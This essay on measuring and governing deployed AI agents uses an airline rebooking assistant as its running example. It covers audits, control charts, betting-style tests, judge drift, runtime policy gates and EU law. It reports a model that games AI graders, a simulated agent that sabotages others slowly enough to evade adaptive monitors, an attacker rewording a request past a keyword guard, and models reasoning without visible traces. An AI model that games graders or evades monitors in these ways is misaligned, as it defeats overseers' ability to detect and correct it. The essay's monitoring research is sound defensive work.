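Retries can undo much of this benefit. If no suitable flight exists, every attempt is wrong, and each has a one-in-ten chance of passing by mistake. An assistant that keeps trying until something passes has a 65 percent chance of getting a wrong answer through within ten independent attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Customers whose requests can't be met are then the most likely to receive a confident wrong answer. The airline can reduce the risk by limiting retries and handing the case to a person when they run out.

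The problem gets worse if a model has learned what its graders reward. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user intended. This is one commentator's impression and not a measurement, but it fits Epoch's finding that the model did much worse on real work than its benchmark results suggest.

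Researchers who build such measures also warn about them. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, AI agents reduced ten kinds of misbehaviour in small models, but the company describes the tests it used as "only proxies for real-world misalignment". *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, a LessWrong post by frmsaul (2026), recommends handing over to AI "number-go-up tasks", whose results anyone can verify, but notes that people still have to decide which numbers are worth raising.

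That decision may get harder as models improve. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) finds that the model's remaining weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or invented facts. An airline can easily test for a booking on a flight that doesn't exist, but it is much harder to test for a booking on a real, fairly priced flight when the customer would have been better off taking the train.

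## How can a deployed model's reliability be observed over time?

An airline can't check for every way a rebooking can go wrong, but it can measure how often its assistant fails customers and whether that rate is rising. According to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), few organisations can reliably assess the quality of a deployed model's output beyond error rates and response times. Neither measure would show that a customer was rebooked on a flight that landed in Boston three hours after their court hearing.

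A pre-launch test score measures one version of a system on one set of tasks. After launch, customers bring new problems, the airline changes its fares, and the supplier may update the model. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) cites research that found substantial changes in ChatGPT's accuracy and style while the version name stayed the same. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, therefore proposes treating a deployed model as a process, like a production line. The main question then becomes whether the system's behavior has changed, rather than whether a particular answer is good.

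In Xie's scheme, the operator records the prompt and context of each interaction, the response, and any feedback that follows. The operator computes a score from each record, such as whether the task succeeded, and monitors the scores over time. If they show that the system has changed, the operator may have to recalibrate its judges' thresholds. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) adds that records from deployment should supply cases for the next round of testing.

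### What to record

For the Boston rebooking, a useful trace would contain the following.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Versions | The model, instructions, gate rules and judge in use at the time |
| Inputs | The customer's messages and the flight search results |
| Proposals | The call to book the 11:40 flight |
| Check results | Every gate and judge passed the call |
| Interventions | None |
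| Outcome | The customer missed the hearing (added later) |

The inputs show whether the search tool left out arrival times or the assistant ignored them. The trace should record proposed actions separately from those carried out, because a gate may have blocked or replaced some of the proposals. *ProcCtrlBench* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2026) also records which earlier step each event depended on, so a reviewer can follow a mistake back to its source.

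*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), a guide for researchers who use models to label data, recommends recording the provider, version or date, numerical precision, batch size and hardware as well as the model's name. Because customers of hosted services usually can't control the precision, the guide also recommends keeping a fixed set of test items, rerunning it after every change, and pausing or rolling back if reliability drops.

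*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes software that records an agent's run as structured events. An operator can replay these events to find which call or decision caused a failure. Replaying the record is different from running the model again on the same request, which may produce a different result.

Traces of customer conversations contain personal data, so an operator may not be allowed to read them. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) describes a service with hundreds of millions of users that monitors structured summaries instead of the original text. An operator can use such summaries to detect that customers have started to ask for different things, but would probably not learn details about an individual customer, such as that they had to be in court by noon.

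Software can easily count blocked actions, but the count does not measure reliability. It would not include the Boston rebooking, for example. In the airline experiment in *Reason Less, Verify More*, four gates rejected 132 calls in 83 of 250 runs. An agent that repeats the same forbidden call adds to the total each time, although it is failing only one customer. The count can also rise because an engineer tightened a rule, or fall because a gate crashed and let everything through.

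### Succeeding every time

An average success rate can hide how erratic an agent is. If an agent succeeds in half of its runs, it may always succeed on half of the tasks, or it may succeed half the time on every task. Researchers tell these cases apart by estimating the probability that $k$ independent runs of a task all succeed, written $\text{pass}^k$, and averaging it over tasks. With $c$ successes in $n$ runs of a task, the estimate is:

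$$\widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The denominator is the number of ways to choose $k$ of the $n$ runs, and the numerator is the number of those choices that contain only successes. Suppose an agent succeeds in 3 of 5 runs and $k$ is 2. Both runs succeeded in three of the ten possible pairs, so the estimate is 0.3.

Squaring the success rate would give 0.36, but this method overestimates, on average, the chance that two runs both succeed. If an agent's true chance of success is 50 percent, two runs will both succeed 25 percent of the time, but squaring the success rate from five runs would give 30 percent on average. The formula with pairs does not have this bias.

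*Reason Less, Verify More* reports these estimates for GPT-4o mini on the 50 airline tasks.

| Runs that must all succeed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gates | 29.6% | 16.8% | 11.6% | 9.2% | 8.0% |
| Four gates | 42.0% | 33.2% | 29.4% | 27.2% | 26.0% |

The agent succeeded in all five runs on four of the 50 tasks without gates and on 13 with them. If every task had had the same 29.6 percent chance of success, the agent would have succeeded five times in a row on only about 0.2 percent of them, so it must have been much more reliable on some tasks than on others.

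A model can also be consistent by failing the same tasks every time. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent attempted 128 tasks eight times each. It never solved 83 of them, always solved 10, and sometimes solved the other 35. Its total number of successes hardly changed between two sessions, going from 103 in 512 runs to 97 in 512.

That stability makes it easier to detect small real changes with a fixed set of tasks. If all 512 runs had been independent with the same chance of success, the success rate would typically have varied by about 1.75 percentage points from session to session. Because most tasks had the same result every time, the estimated variation was only about 1 point.

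Current leading models are also less consistent than their single-try scores suggest. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, arranged in groups of four closely related versions. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The best five models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try, but they averaged 86 percent when they had to be right across repeated tries and related versions. All five scored 100 percent when one success in several tries was enough, so they could do the tasks but didn't do so every time.

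The researchers kept only starting prompts that at least one of five models had got wrong in four attempts. The results therefore don't estimate how often models fail at ordinary easy tasks. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, so an assistant that handles only text may do better.

An airline can test its assistant's consistency by repeatedly replaying recorded requests on a copy of its booking system, since it can't ask a customer to make the same request five times. This measures consistency on past requests. To see how the assistant is serving this week's customers, the airline has to look at this week's sessions.

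### A weekly audit

Suppose the assistant handles 10,000 sessions in a week. The controls block 300 and release 9,700. Reviewers check 200 of the released sessions, chosen at random, and find that 6 were off-objective. The estimated failure rate among released sessions is 3 percent, or about 290 sessions.

The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1.1 to 6.4 percent, or roughly 110 to 620 sessions. If the true rate were 1.1 percent, a sample of 200 would contain six or more failures only about 2.5 percent of the time, and if it were 6.4 percent, the sample would contain six or fewer about as rarely. Rates outside this range would make the audit's result even less likely.

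The interval is valid only if every released session had the same chance of selection. Reviewers could find more failures, and perhaps ones more useful for repairs, by reading sessions in which customers complained, but the failure rate in those sessions would be a poor estimate of the rate in the others.

If the reviewers had found no failures in their random sample of 200 sessions, the airline could say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate was below about 1.5 percent. That would allow up to about 145 off-objective sessions in the week. If there had been 50 such sessions, the sample would have missed all of them about 35 percent of the time. To show that the long-run rate is below 0.1 percent, the airline would need about 3,000 checks without a failure. At 200 checks a week, this would take 15 weeks, and the system would have to stay the same throughout.

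Small audits also make it hard to compare one week with another. If the next week's audit found 12 failures instead of 6, the estimated failure rate would double, but chance could still explain the difference.

### Control charts

Factories have long used control charts to decide which changes deserve attention. The operator first measures how much a quantity varies when all is well, then sets limits around its average:

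$$\hat\mu \pm k\hat\sigma$$

Here $\hat\mu$ is the average, $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation, and $k$ is often 3. Suppose many earlier audits put the normal failure rate at 3 percent. A sample of 200 then contains 6 failures on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.4. The upper limit is 6 + 3 × 2.4, or about 13.2, so the airline investigates when an audit finds 14 or more.

If the failure rate stays at 3 percent, this rule causes a false alarm about once in six years. If the rate doubles to 6 percent, each weekly audit has roughly a 31 percent chance of raising the alarm, so the airline will wait about three weeks on average to learn of it. A larger weekly sample would shorten the wait.

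The airline also has to choose which period counts as normal. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) studied this choice in a simulation of five agents that exchanged answers to 50 questions. The correct answers to ten of the questions changed over time, so the agents had to keep learning. A chart with a fixed baseline repeatedly raised alarms over this legitimate learning. A chart that calculated its limits from the latest 200 steps mostly avoided them.

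The researchers then had one agent sabotage the others by giving useless answers, gradually increasing how often it did so to 75 percent of the time. The adaptive chart clearly detected the change when it took 10 steps. When it took 800, the chart's limits moved with the decline and the agent mostly escaped detection, although the other agents' accuracy fell and stayed low. Helm and colleagues prove that a sufficiently slow saboteur can evade any adaptive chart of this kind, as long as the damage stays within a limit that depends on the system. They conjecture that the same trade-off applies to every monitor.

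An airline could use both kinds of chart. An adaptive chart of weekly audits would allow for changes such as the holiday season, while a fixed set of test requests would reveal a slow decline in the assistant itself. The fixed set would still miss a decline on requests unlike those in the set.

### Tests that allow continual checking

People with a dashboard may check the results every day and act when something seems wrong, but ordinary statistical tests don't allow for this. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) notes that traditional confidence intervals are valid only when the sample size is chosen in advance. If an airline runs an independent test every week, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93 percent.

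Some newer methods limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the operator looks. They work like a series of bets against the claim that all is well. Suppose that claim is that no more than 3 percent of sessions fail, and the airline wants to detect a rise to 6 percent. It starts with an imaginary stake of 1. After each randomly audited session, it multiplies the stake by the probability of that result at a 6 percent failure rate, divided by its probability at 3 percent:

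$$W_t = W_{t-1} \times \begin{cases} 0.06/0.03 = 2 & \text{if the session failed} \\ 0.94/0.97 \approx 0.969 & \text{if it succeeded} \end{cases}$$

If the true rate is 3 percent, the average multiplier is 0.03 × 2 + 0.97 × 0.969, or about 1, so the bet makes no profit on average. In 1939, the mathematician Jean Ville proved that the probability of the stake in such a game ever reaching $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. To keep the chance of a false alarm to at most 5 percent, the airline therefore raises the alarm when the stake reaches 20. *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes* (2026) uses the same rule to detect machine-written text and calls the running stake an e-process.

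An audit with 6 failures in 200 sessions would reduce the stake from 1 to about 0.14. An audit with 12 failures would raise it to about 11, and a second such audit would take it past 20. The airline can check the stake after every session and decide whether to stop or continue without losing the guarantee.

A long good period makes this simple version slow to react. After ten typical weeks at 3 percent, the stake would be a few billionths. If the failure rate then doubled, the stake would take about nine weeks to reach 20. Methods called e-detectors are designed to detect a change that may begin at any time. They control the average time between false alarms instead of the chance of ever having one.

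The guarantee also depends on an accurate description of normal behaviour. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) tested e-detectors on real forecasting data that broke the detectors' assumptions, and the detectors raised alarms in all 135 runs at every threshold. The study also found that an automatic response to alarms from a similar test did damage. An airline whose assistant fails more often in every snowstorm should account for the weather in its baseline and have a person investigate an alarm before software switches to another model.

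### Has the system changed, or the judge?

Many operators use a language model as a judge to score an assistant's sessions because human review is expensive. If the scores fall, the assistant may have got worse, or the supplier may have changed the judge. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two with a fixed set of "anchors", examples that people have already scored. The current judge rescores these anchors at regular intervals. The anchors and their human scores never change, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores changes, the judge must have changed.

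Li ran one betting test on the ordinary sessions and another on the anchors. If the anchor test raises an alarm first, or soon after the other test, the method attributes the change to the judge. Li evaluated the method on two public datasets, one of assistant replies and one of summaries, by simulating streams of 1,200 items in which a change could occur after item 300.

On assistant replies, repeating an ordinary test after every new anchor score raised false alarms in 75 percent of the streams in which nothing changed, compared with 3 percent for the betting test. When Li replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method detected the change in all 60 runs with assistant replies and in 50 of 60 with summaries.

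Li also gave the original judge stricter instructions, which lowered its scores and made the assistant seem worse. The method correctly returned the verdict "judge" in 110 of 120 runs with assistant replies. In half of those 120 runs, the assistant had also got worse. "Judge" still counts as the correct verdict there, because the judge's scores are no longer reliable evidence about the assistant. An operator who gets this verdict should therefore repair the judge and then test the assistant again.

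The setup used 200 anchors and scored one after every five ordinary items. With only 50 anchors, scored a quarter as often, the method wrongly attributed the change to the assistant in 48 of 60 runs where a large simulated change had affected only the judge. The larger setup still missed 17 of 60 real declines in the assistant's replies, and it cost about 64 percent as much as having the strong judge score every item.

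Li's results also show why an operator should monitor groups of sessions separately. When a mild decline affected only one topic, separate tests detected it, but a test that pooled all topics never did. An airline that looks only at its overall rate could miss that its assistant gives worse flights to customers who write in Spanish. Separate tests need a higher threshold to keep the same overall limit on false alarms. With ten groups and a 5 percent limit, each stake has to reach 200 instead of 20.

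### Error budgets

An operator also has to decide how many failures are acceptable. Engineers who run large websites use an error budget, which *Site Reliability Engineering (SRE) and Observations on SRE Process* (2025) defines as 100 percent minus the target success rate. *The CASE Framework* (2026) applies the idea to agents:

$$B = (1 - \text{target}) \times N$$

Here $N$ is the number of decisions. If the airline treats each session as one decision and aims for 98 percent success in 10,000 sessions a week, its weekly budget is 200 failures. *The CASE Framework* proposes giving agents more freedom while plenty of the budget remains and sending more decisions to people as it runs down. Once the budget is gone, the operator stops extending the agents' freedom.

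A website can usually count its failed requests, but an airline has to estimate its off-objective sessions. The audit's estimate of 290 failures is above the budget of 200, but its interval of 110 to 620 includes 200. The airline therefore can't tell from one audit whether it has exceeded the budget. An automatic rule that used only the estimate would often tighten or loosen control by chance.

Confirming that a service meets a smaller failure budget takes a larger audit sample. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) argues that different uses of the same model need different budgets and proposes at most 5 weighted failures per 1,000 requests for customer-facing services. If each off-objective session counts as one failure, the airline's weekly budget is 50. Confirming that the airline meets this target would take about 600 sampled sessions without a failure, so a sample of 200 is too small even if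 it contains none.

### What the measurements can miss

Some outcomes become known late or never. A reviewer who reads the Boston conversation the same evening can't know whether the customer reached the hearing. The customer may complain a month later, or may choose another airline next time without complaining. The airline can contact a random sample of customers after their trips, but some won't reply, and those who do may differ from the rest.

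While waiting for outcomes, an operator can watch the traces for warning signs. In 200 coding cases, He and colleagues at the mapping company Amap found that task failure was most strongly linked to long chains of actions and to steps that led nowhere. Reviewers can use such signs to decide where to look first, but they still need the outcomes, because an agent can also fail in a single step, for example by booking the wrong flight.

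Audits can miss failures when the auditor lacks the same information as the assistant. If the search results contain no arrival times, neither a model nor a person who reads only the trace will have them. Suppose reviewers recognise only two thirds of off-objective sessions. The 6 failures they find then correspond to about 9 in the sample, which puts the true rate at about 4.5 percent rather than 3. The confidence interval doesn't account for this because it covers only sampling error. For some sessions, the airline could let reviewers look up the flight records and call the customer.

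The outcomes of the 300 blocked sessions are also unknown. Some of those customers may have asked for something the fare rules forbid, while others may have given up on a reasonable request. The failure rate across all 10,000 sessions would be about 2.9 percent if all 300 eventually got the right result and about 5.9 percent if none did. The airline can narrow this range by following up a random sample of blocked sessions, but it can't observe what the assistant would have done without the block.

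A target can also change how people run the system. Suppose managers reward the team for a low failure rate among released sessions. The team tightens the controls, which then block 1,000 more sessions, 150 of which would have been off-objective. The failure rate falls from 3 to about 1.6 percent, but 850 customers whose sessions would have gone well are blocked. *The CASE Framework* also recommends targets for reducing manual oversight. A team could meet such a target by making oversight unnecessary or simply by checking less, in which case it would also find fewer failures.

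Finally, traces may become less informative as models improve. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and reviewers use this text to understand mistakes and detect bad intentions. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a December report from the UK AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. For example, it found that models can increasingly solve hard problems without writing down their reasoning, a result described in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

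If an assistant books a flight that lands after a traveler's noon deadline, the airline can audit which flight it booked and when it landed, because those facts don't depend on the model's account of its actions. But without visible reasoning, reviewers may be unable to tell whether the assistant's reasoning left out the deadline or included it and led to the cheaper flight anyway.

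## Do runtime controls make a generative model more governable?

If the airline's audits show that its assistant keeps overlooking customers' deadlines, how governable the assistant is depends on what the airline can do next. A runtime control layer lets the airline change and enforce rules quickly, but it can't determine which rules are good or ensure that a hurried supervisor reads carefully.

### Six powers to test

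Governability consists of several powers, and an operator can test each one separately.

| Power | What a control layer supplies | What the airline still has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Set a rule | Software that applies it | A decision about what the rule should be |
| Change it without retraining | A new version that applies from the next action | Tests of the new version |
| Enforce it | A gate that blocks breaches | Accurate records and a gate that no action can bypass |
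| Intervene in time | Alarms, holds and requests for approval | Somebody who can respond before the harm occurs |
| Stop the system | A switch outside the model | A safe point at which to stop |
| Assign responsibility afterwards | A trace with rule versions and approvals | A named owner for each rule |

Stopping the assistant partway through a task can itself cause harm. If a supervisor halts the assistant after it has cancelled an old booking but before it has made the new one, the customer has no flight. The airline can avoid this by making the two steps a single transaction.

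*Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy layer for changing rules without retraining in CUGA, an open-source agent from IBM. Operators write policies as text files, and the software applies them while the agent works. Some policies block a request or pause a risky tool call until a person approves it. Others only add instructions, such as the order in which to use tools.

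On 26 back-office tasks, the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B succeeded 46 percent of the time with no policies, 72 percent with two and 78 percent with five. Some of the policies dealt with faults in these same tasks, including one that warned the agent about data services that often returned errors. The results are therefore weak evidence about new tasks, but they show that an operator can correct known faults in a working agent without changing its model. Much of the gain probably came from the added instructions, which a model can ignore.

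The blocking policies also have gaps. CUGA's first guard looks for keywords or requests with a similar meaning. In a demonstration, it stopped a request to delete every contact in a customer database. Shlomov and colleagues then simulated an attacker who had reworded a harmful request to get past the guard, and the agent wrote code to delete a database. A second policy recognised the tool in that code and paused the run for approval. The first guard alone would not have enforced the operator's rule.

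### Which rules belong in a gate?

Koch proposes a method for deciding which requirements a gate should enforce. The operator starts with a goal from a law, a standard or a company policy, and rewrites it as a control tuple, a list of seven entries:

$$\kappa = \langle a, x, r, \phi, \delta, \epsilon, o \rangle$$

In the rule that only approved vendors may receive purchase orders, the acting party $a$ is the purchasing agent, the action $x$ is creating an order, and the resource $r$ is the vendor record. The condition $\phi$ is that the vendor is on the approved list, and the decision $\delta$ is to allow or deny. The evidence $\epsilon$ is a signed record of the decision, and the owner $o$ is the procurement department. Without $\epsilon$ and $o$, a gate could still block an order to an unapproved vendor, but nobody could show later that it had done so or who was responsible for the rule.

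The operator then asks six questions about the rule:

- Would it be too late to deal with the harm after the action?
- Can software observe the relevant facts beforehand?
- Is the rule precise?
- Does it need little social or ethical judgement?
- Is a mistake hard to undo?
- Will the log show clearly what the control did?

The more often the answer is yes, the better the rule suits a gate. Koch applies these questions to five requirements for the purchasing agent.

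| Requirement | Suitability for runtime enforcement | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| Only approved vendors receive orders | High | A restricted vendor directory and a check before each order |
| Purchases above 5,000 euros need approval | High | A gate that waits for an identified approver |
| The agent can use only the systems it needs | High to medium | Limited credentials and checks on particular tools |
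| Every change is attributable and can be replayed | Medium to high | Recording during the run, then storage and replay |
| Supplier ranking is fair, explainable and open to challenge | Low | Design of the ranking, regular audits and human review |

Supplier ranking scores low because two people with all the facts may still disagree about whether it is fair. Koch's method sends ambiguous or high-impact decisions to a person by default. Koch also recommends limiting an agent's tools before adding gates. A vendor list is much easier to enforce if the agent has no other way to spend money.

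Nobody has tested whether organisations that use this method choose better controls, and Koch lists such a test as future work. The six questions have no weights, so two teams could reach different conclusions about the same rule. Even a rule that scores well can have a loophole. If the gate checks each order separately, an agent can avoid needing approval for an 8,000-euro purchase by splitting it into two orders of 4,000 euros.

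### Making a rule depend on the run so far

To close that loophole, the gate has to take earlier orders into account. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, argue that many violations are properties of a sequence of actions. An airline's assistant may have good reasons to read a customer's medical note and to email a hotel, but doing one after the other could leak private information. They therefore define a policy as a function of the whole run so far:

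$$\pi_j(A, P_i, s^*, \Sigma) \to [0,1]$$

Here $A$ identifies the agent, $P_i$ is the record of its first $i$ steps, and $s^*$ is the action it proposes next. $\Sigma$ is information the control layer keeps about all the company's agents. The result is supposed to be the probability that the action would break policy $j$. The same inputs always give the same result, so an auditor can reproduce each decision.

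One of their policies limits the release of sensitive data. Suppose the airline rates data from 0 (public) to 4 (most sensitive). A message to an outsider scores the highest rating of any data the assistant has read so far, divided by 4, and every other action scores 0. An email to a hotel scores 0 if the assistant has read only the timetable, and 0.75 once it has also read a medical note rated 3. The airline could allow low-scoring actions, hold medium-scoring ones for approval and block high-scoring ones.

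The spending cap and FORGE's rules on information flow also use an agent's history. Kaptein and colleagues add the shared information in $\Sigma$. At a bank, for example, an advisory agent that has read about a confidential deal might ask a trading agent for help. Each agent may be acting within its own permissions, so a gate needs information about both to detect the problem.

The scores are less exact than the notation suggests. A score of 0.75 is a ratio of two sensitivity ratings, and nothing shows that three quarters of such emails break the policy. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that real probabilities would require many labelled runs, which nobody has yet. They combine several policies with this formula:

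$$v_i = 1 - \prod_j (1-\pi_j)$$

Ten policies that each give a score of 0.1 produce a combined score of about 0.65, so a gate may block an action that no single policy would have stopped. Operators are advised to run a new policy without enforcement first and look at what it would have blocked.

Their proposed limit on violations across all agents has a further weakness, because it counts only the score at the last step of each task. Suppose the gate lets the email to the hotel through, and the assistant then finishes by saving an internal note. The last step scores 0, so the email adds nothing to the total. Using the highest score in each task would avoid this. Kaptein and colleagues report no experiments, and all three have ties to Kyvvu, a company developing software of this kind.

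### What law and standards ask for

The European Union's AI Act makes several of the six powers legal requirements for high-risk systems. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the fields covered. An assistant that only rebooks flights probably falls outside these fields, but the requirements are a useful standard for it.

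In March 2026, Kaptein and colleagues expected the requirements to apply from August. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has since amended the Act, and its preamble mentions delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the listed fields and from 2 August 2028 to those under the EU's existing product legislation.

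The European Commission's *Article 12* page states that high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12* lists the purposes of these records, including identifying risks and monitoring the system in use. A trace of proposed actions, gate decisions and rule versions would do much to meet this requirement.

The European Commission's *Article 14* page covers human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and interrupt the system so that it comes "to a halt in a safe state". A control layer can provide the stop button, but the organisation has to train its overseers and give them the authority to intervene.

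The Act also requires accuracy and continued monitoring. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, providers must declare a system's accuracy and how they measured it. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* adds that the system must perform consistently throughout its lifecycle. The Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy, so the provider has to justify a number. appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* explains that providers must also collect and review experience from the system's use after it is sold. A count of blocked actions would not meet either the accuracy or the monitoring requirement.

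Since 2 December 2026, the amended Act has banned certain systems that can generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. For systems not intended for this, the ban depends partly on whether the provider has reasonable safeguards. The amending regulation lists "runtime prompt guardrails" as a possible safeguard. Under the regulation, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A provider can therefore rely on an imperfect filter, but needs evidence that it works.

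In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage with agents. In January 2026, it asked for information about their security. Koch lists two further steps in February: an AI Agent Standards Initiative and a draft on how organisations should establish an agent's identity and authorise its actions. Koch points out that general frameworks from NIST and the standards body ISO describe management processes but don't define rules that software can run. A company could follow one of these frameworks and still have no meaningful runtime controls on its agent.

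### A record that a control ran

The trace of the Boston rebooking shows that every control ran and every check passed, yet the customer missed the hearing. Koch likewise notes that proof that a guardrail ran is not proof of safety. A signed log makes the record hard to alter later, but it doesn't improve the rule the guardrail enforces.

Some rules require only that another control has run. One policy from Kaptein and colleagues lets an agent act on personal data only if the trace already contains a privacy check. It allows the action even if that check gave the wrong answer. The airline therefore needs logs to show whether its controls ran, and audits of a random sample of sessions to show how customers fared.

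A good trace is still essential for assigning responsibility. If the assistant cancels the wrong booking, the airline can use the trace to find out whether the gate failed, the rule was wrong, or a supervisor approved the call. Each of these problems has a different owner and needs a different repair. To protect the personal data in traces, Kaptein and colleagues suggest letting auditors see the decisions but allowing only people who investigate incidents to see the content of each step.

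### When people approve everything

Human approval is one way to deal with actions that no rule can judge, but it takes up people's time and attention. Suppose the assistant makes 4,000 booking changes a week and each approval takes two minutes. Reviewing them all would take about 133 hours a week, more than three full-time jobs. If only the 100 most expensive changes need approval, reviewing them takes a little over three hours.

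Supervisors' attention is a bigger problem than their time. If one request in 200 is wrong, a supervisor who approves everything without reading it will be right 99.5 percent of the time. The airline can check whether supervisors are paying attention by mixing in test requests that they should refuse.

The AI Act recognises this tendency, known as automation bias, and requires providers to enable the people who oversee a high-risk system to remain aware that they may rely on it too much. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for reducing this bias between the companies that supply systems and those that use them. An airline's supplier can put a warning on the approval screen, but the airline decides how many requests each supervisor handles.

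Kaptein and colleagues argue that approval is only one step in a run, and that an operator still needs rules for when to ask for it and what to show the approver. For example, one of their own policies lets a high-risk agent act outside the company if an approval appears anywhere earlier in the run. Taken literally, this policy means that a supervisor who approves a harmless email to a hotel also allows a later email containing a passport number. A safer policy would tie each approval to one exact action and require a new approval if anything in that action changed.

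The approval screen should also show the facts that bear on the decision. A supervisor can easily accept "Approve change to the 11:40 flight?" but has a reason to refuse if the screen also shows "The customer needs to arrive by noon, and this flight lands at 3:00 p.m." The software can show this only if the assistant has recorded the deadline.

### What a precise rule leaves out

A precise rule can also cover less than the broad duty it is meant to enforce. Koch calls the test for this policy fidelity and warns that a control may turn a broad requirement into "a misleading heuristic". For instance, an engineer might try to make supplier rankings fair by requiring at least three suppliers in every list. The gate could enforce this rule perfectly while the same supplier came first every time.

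The airline could make a similar mistake with its duty to help disabled passengers. A rule that the assistant must offer wheelchair help in every conversation is easy to check, but the assistant could obey it and still book a connection too short for a passenger in a wheelchair. Managers who see only the report on compliance with the rule will believe that the airline is meeting its duty.

This is a reason to keep the original duty on record next to the rule and give both an owner, who can have people audit the part that the gate doesn't cover. The rule is still worth keeping, because an offer of help in every conversation is better than one that depends on which tokens the model produces.

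### Who controls the rules?

Whoever can edit a control layer's rules has a great deal of power. In the system that Kaptein and colleagues describe, a policy change affects every agent immediately. They warn that an attacker who takes over the control layer could make it approve prohibited actions. An employee with the same access could do this by mistake.

The airline can test rule changes on recorded runs, keep the old version ready and require a second person to approve each change. These measures protect the airline but do little for customers. If managers decide that the assistant must never mention a refund customers are entitled to, the control layer can help them enforce that decision in every conversation. Customers would then be worse off even though the assistant was highly governable.

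A regulator or court can read written rules and ask who approved them, which is one advantage they have over tendencies in a model's weights. Customers benefit from this only if someone outside the team that writes the rules can inspect them, and if customers can challenge a decision and reach a person with the authority to change it.

### Do some models give no warning?

An operator also can't intervene during a run without some sign that intervention is needed. *Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* reports that some models give no such sign. The study tested six small models, with up to 7 billion parameters, for a sudden change in their activations before they settled on a wrong answer. Three couldn't reliably follow the test's format. Of the other three, Phi-3-mini showed this change 57 tokens before settling on its answer, while Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B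 didn't show it.

The main example weakens this conclusion. The models had to start with 8, double it, subtract 4, and multiply by the number of steps so far, with an expected answer of 36. To induce an error, the prompt defined "step" so that reading the problem also counted, which led to 48. A model that answered 48 was following the given definition, so the missing signal may show only that the model accepted an instruction, which reveals little about its ordinary mistakes.

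The study also tested only three models. If we treat them as a random sample, a result of two in three is compatible with a true share of anywhere from 9 to 99 percent. When the decoder sampled at a temperature of 0.7, even Phi-3-mini gave the signal in only 17 of 50 runs. The matching 50 runs for Mistral used a different version of the model. The paper does not include the formula for the signal, and its author's company sells governability assessments.

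The study also concludes that a model's initial training fixes the signal and that light fine-tuning can't create or remove it. It measures the signal as the ratio between the detector's readings on a misleading prompt and on a helpful one. After one kind of fine-tuning, Mistral's ratio stayed near 1, but both readings fell from more than 100 to about 2. Such a large drop makes it hard to accept that the signal is fixed.

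A 57-token warning gives about one to two seconds' notice on a home computer and less than a second on data-centre hardware. That is enough time for software to react, but not for a person. A gate that checks a finished tool call against reliable records works without the warning.

### Is there enough time to intervene?

Controls that wait for a sign of trouble have to act faster than the harm develops. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a preliminary paper by two Federal Reserve researchers giving their own views, write this as:

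$$\mathbb{E}[D] + \tau_{\text{react}} < T_{\text{esc}}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[D]$ is the average time to detect the problem, $\tau_{\text{react}}$ is the time to respond, and $T_{\text{esc}}$ is the time before the system crosses its safety limit. For a monitor that takes readings at regular intervals, the average detection time is:

$$\mathbb{E}[D] = \Delta\left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{I}\right)$$

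In the paper's example, a trading agent's borrowing is drifting towards its limit and would reach it in 20 seconds. The monitor takes a reading every 0.1 seconds ($\Delta$), the tolerance for false alarms ($\alpha$) is 0.001, and the amount of evidence in each reading ($I$) is 0.2. The monitor needs about 35 readings, or 3.5 seconds, to collect enough evidence to act. The response takes another 0.05 seconds, so the control stops the drift in time.

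Detection takes 35 readings in this example, so with one reading every 30 seconds it would take more than 17 minutes. Even one reading per second would be too slow. To fit 35 readings into 20 seconds, the interval can be at most about 0.57 seconds. The operator also needs a safety margin, because the drift is partly random. If the control stops the agent after exactly 20 seconds, the agent will already have crossed the limit in at least half of all cases.

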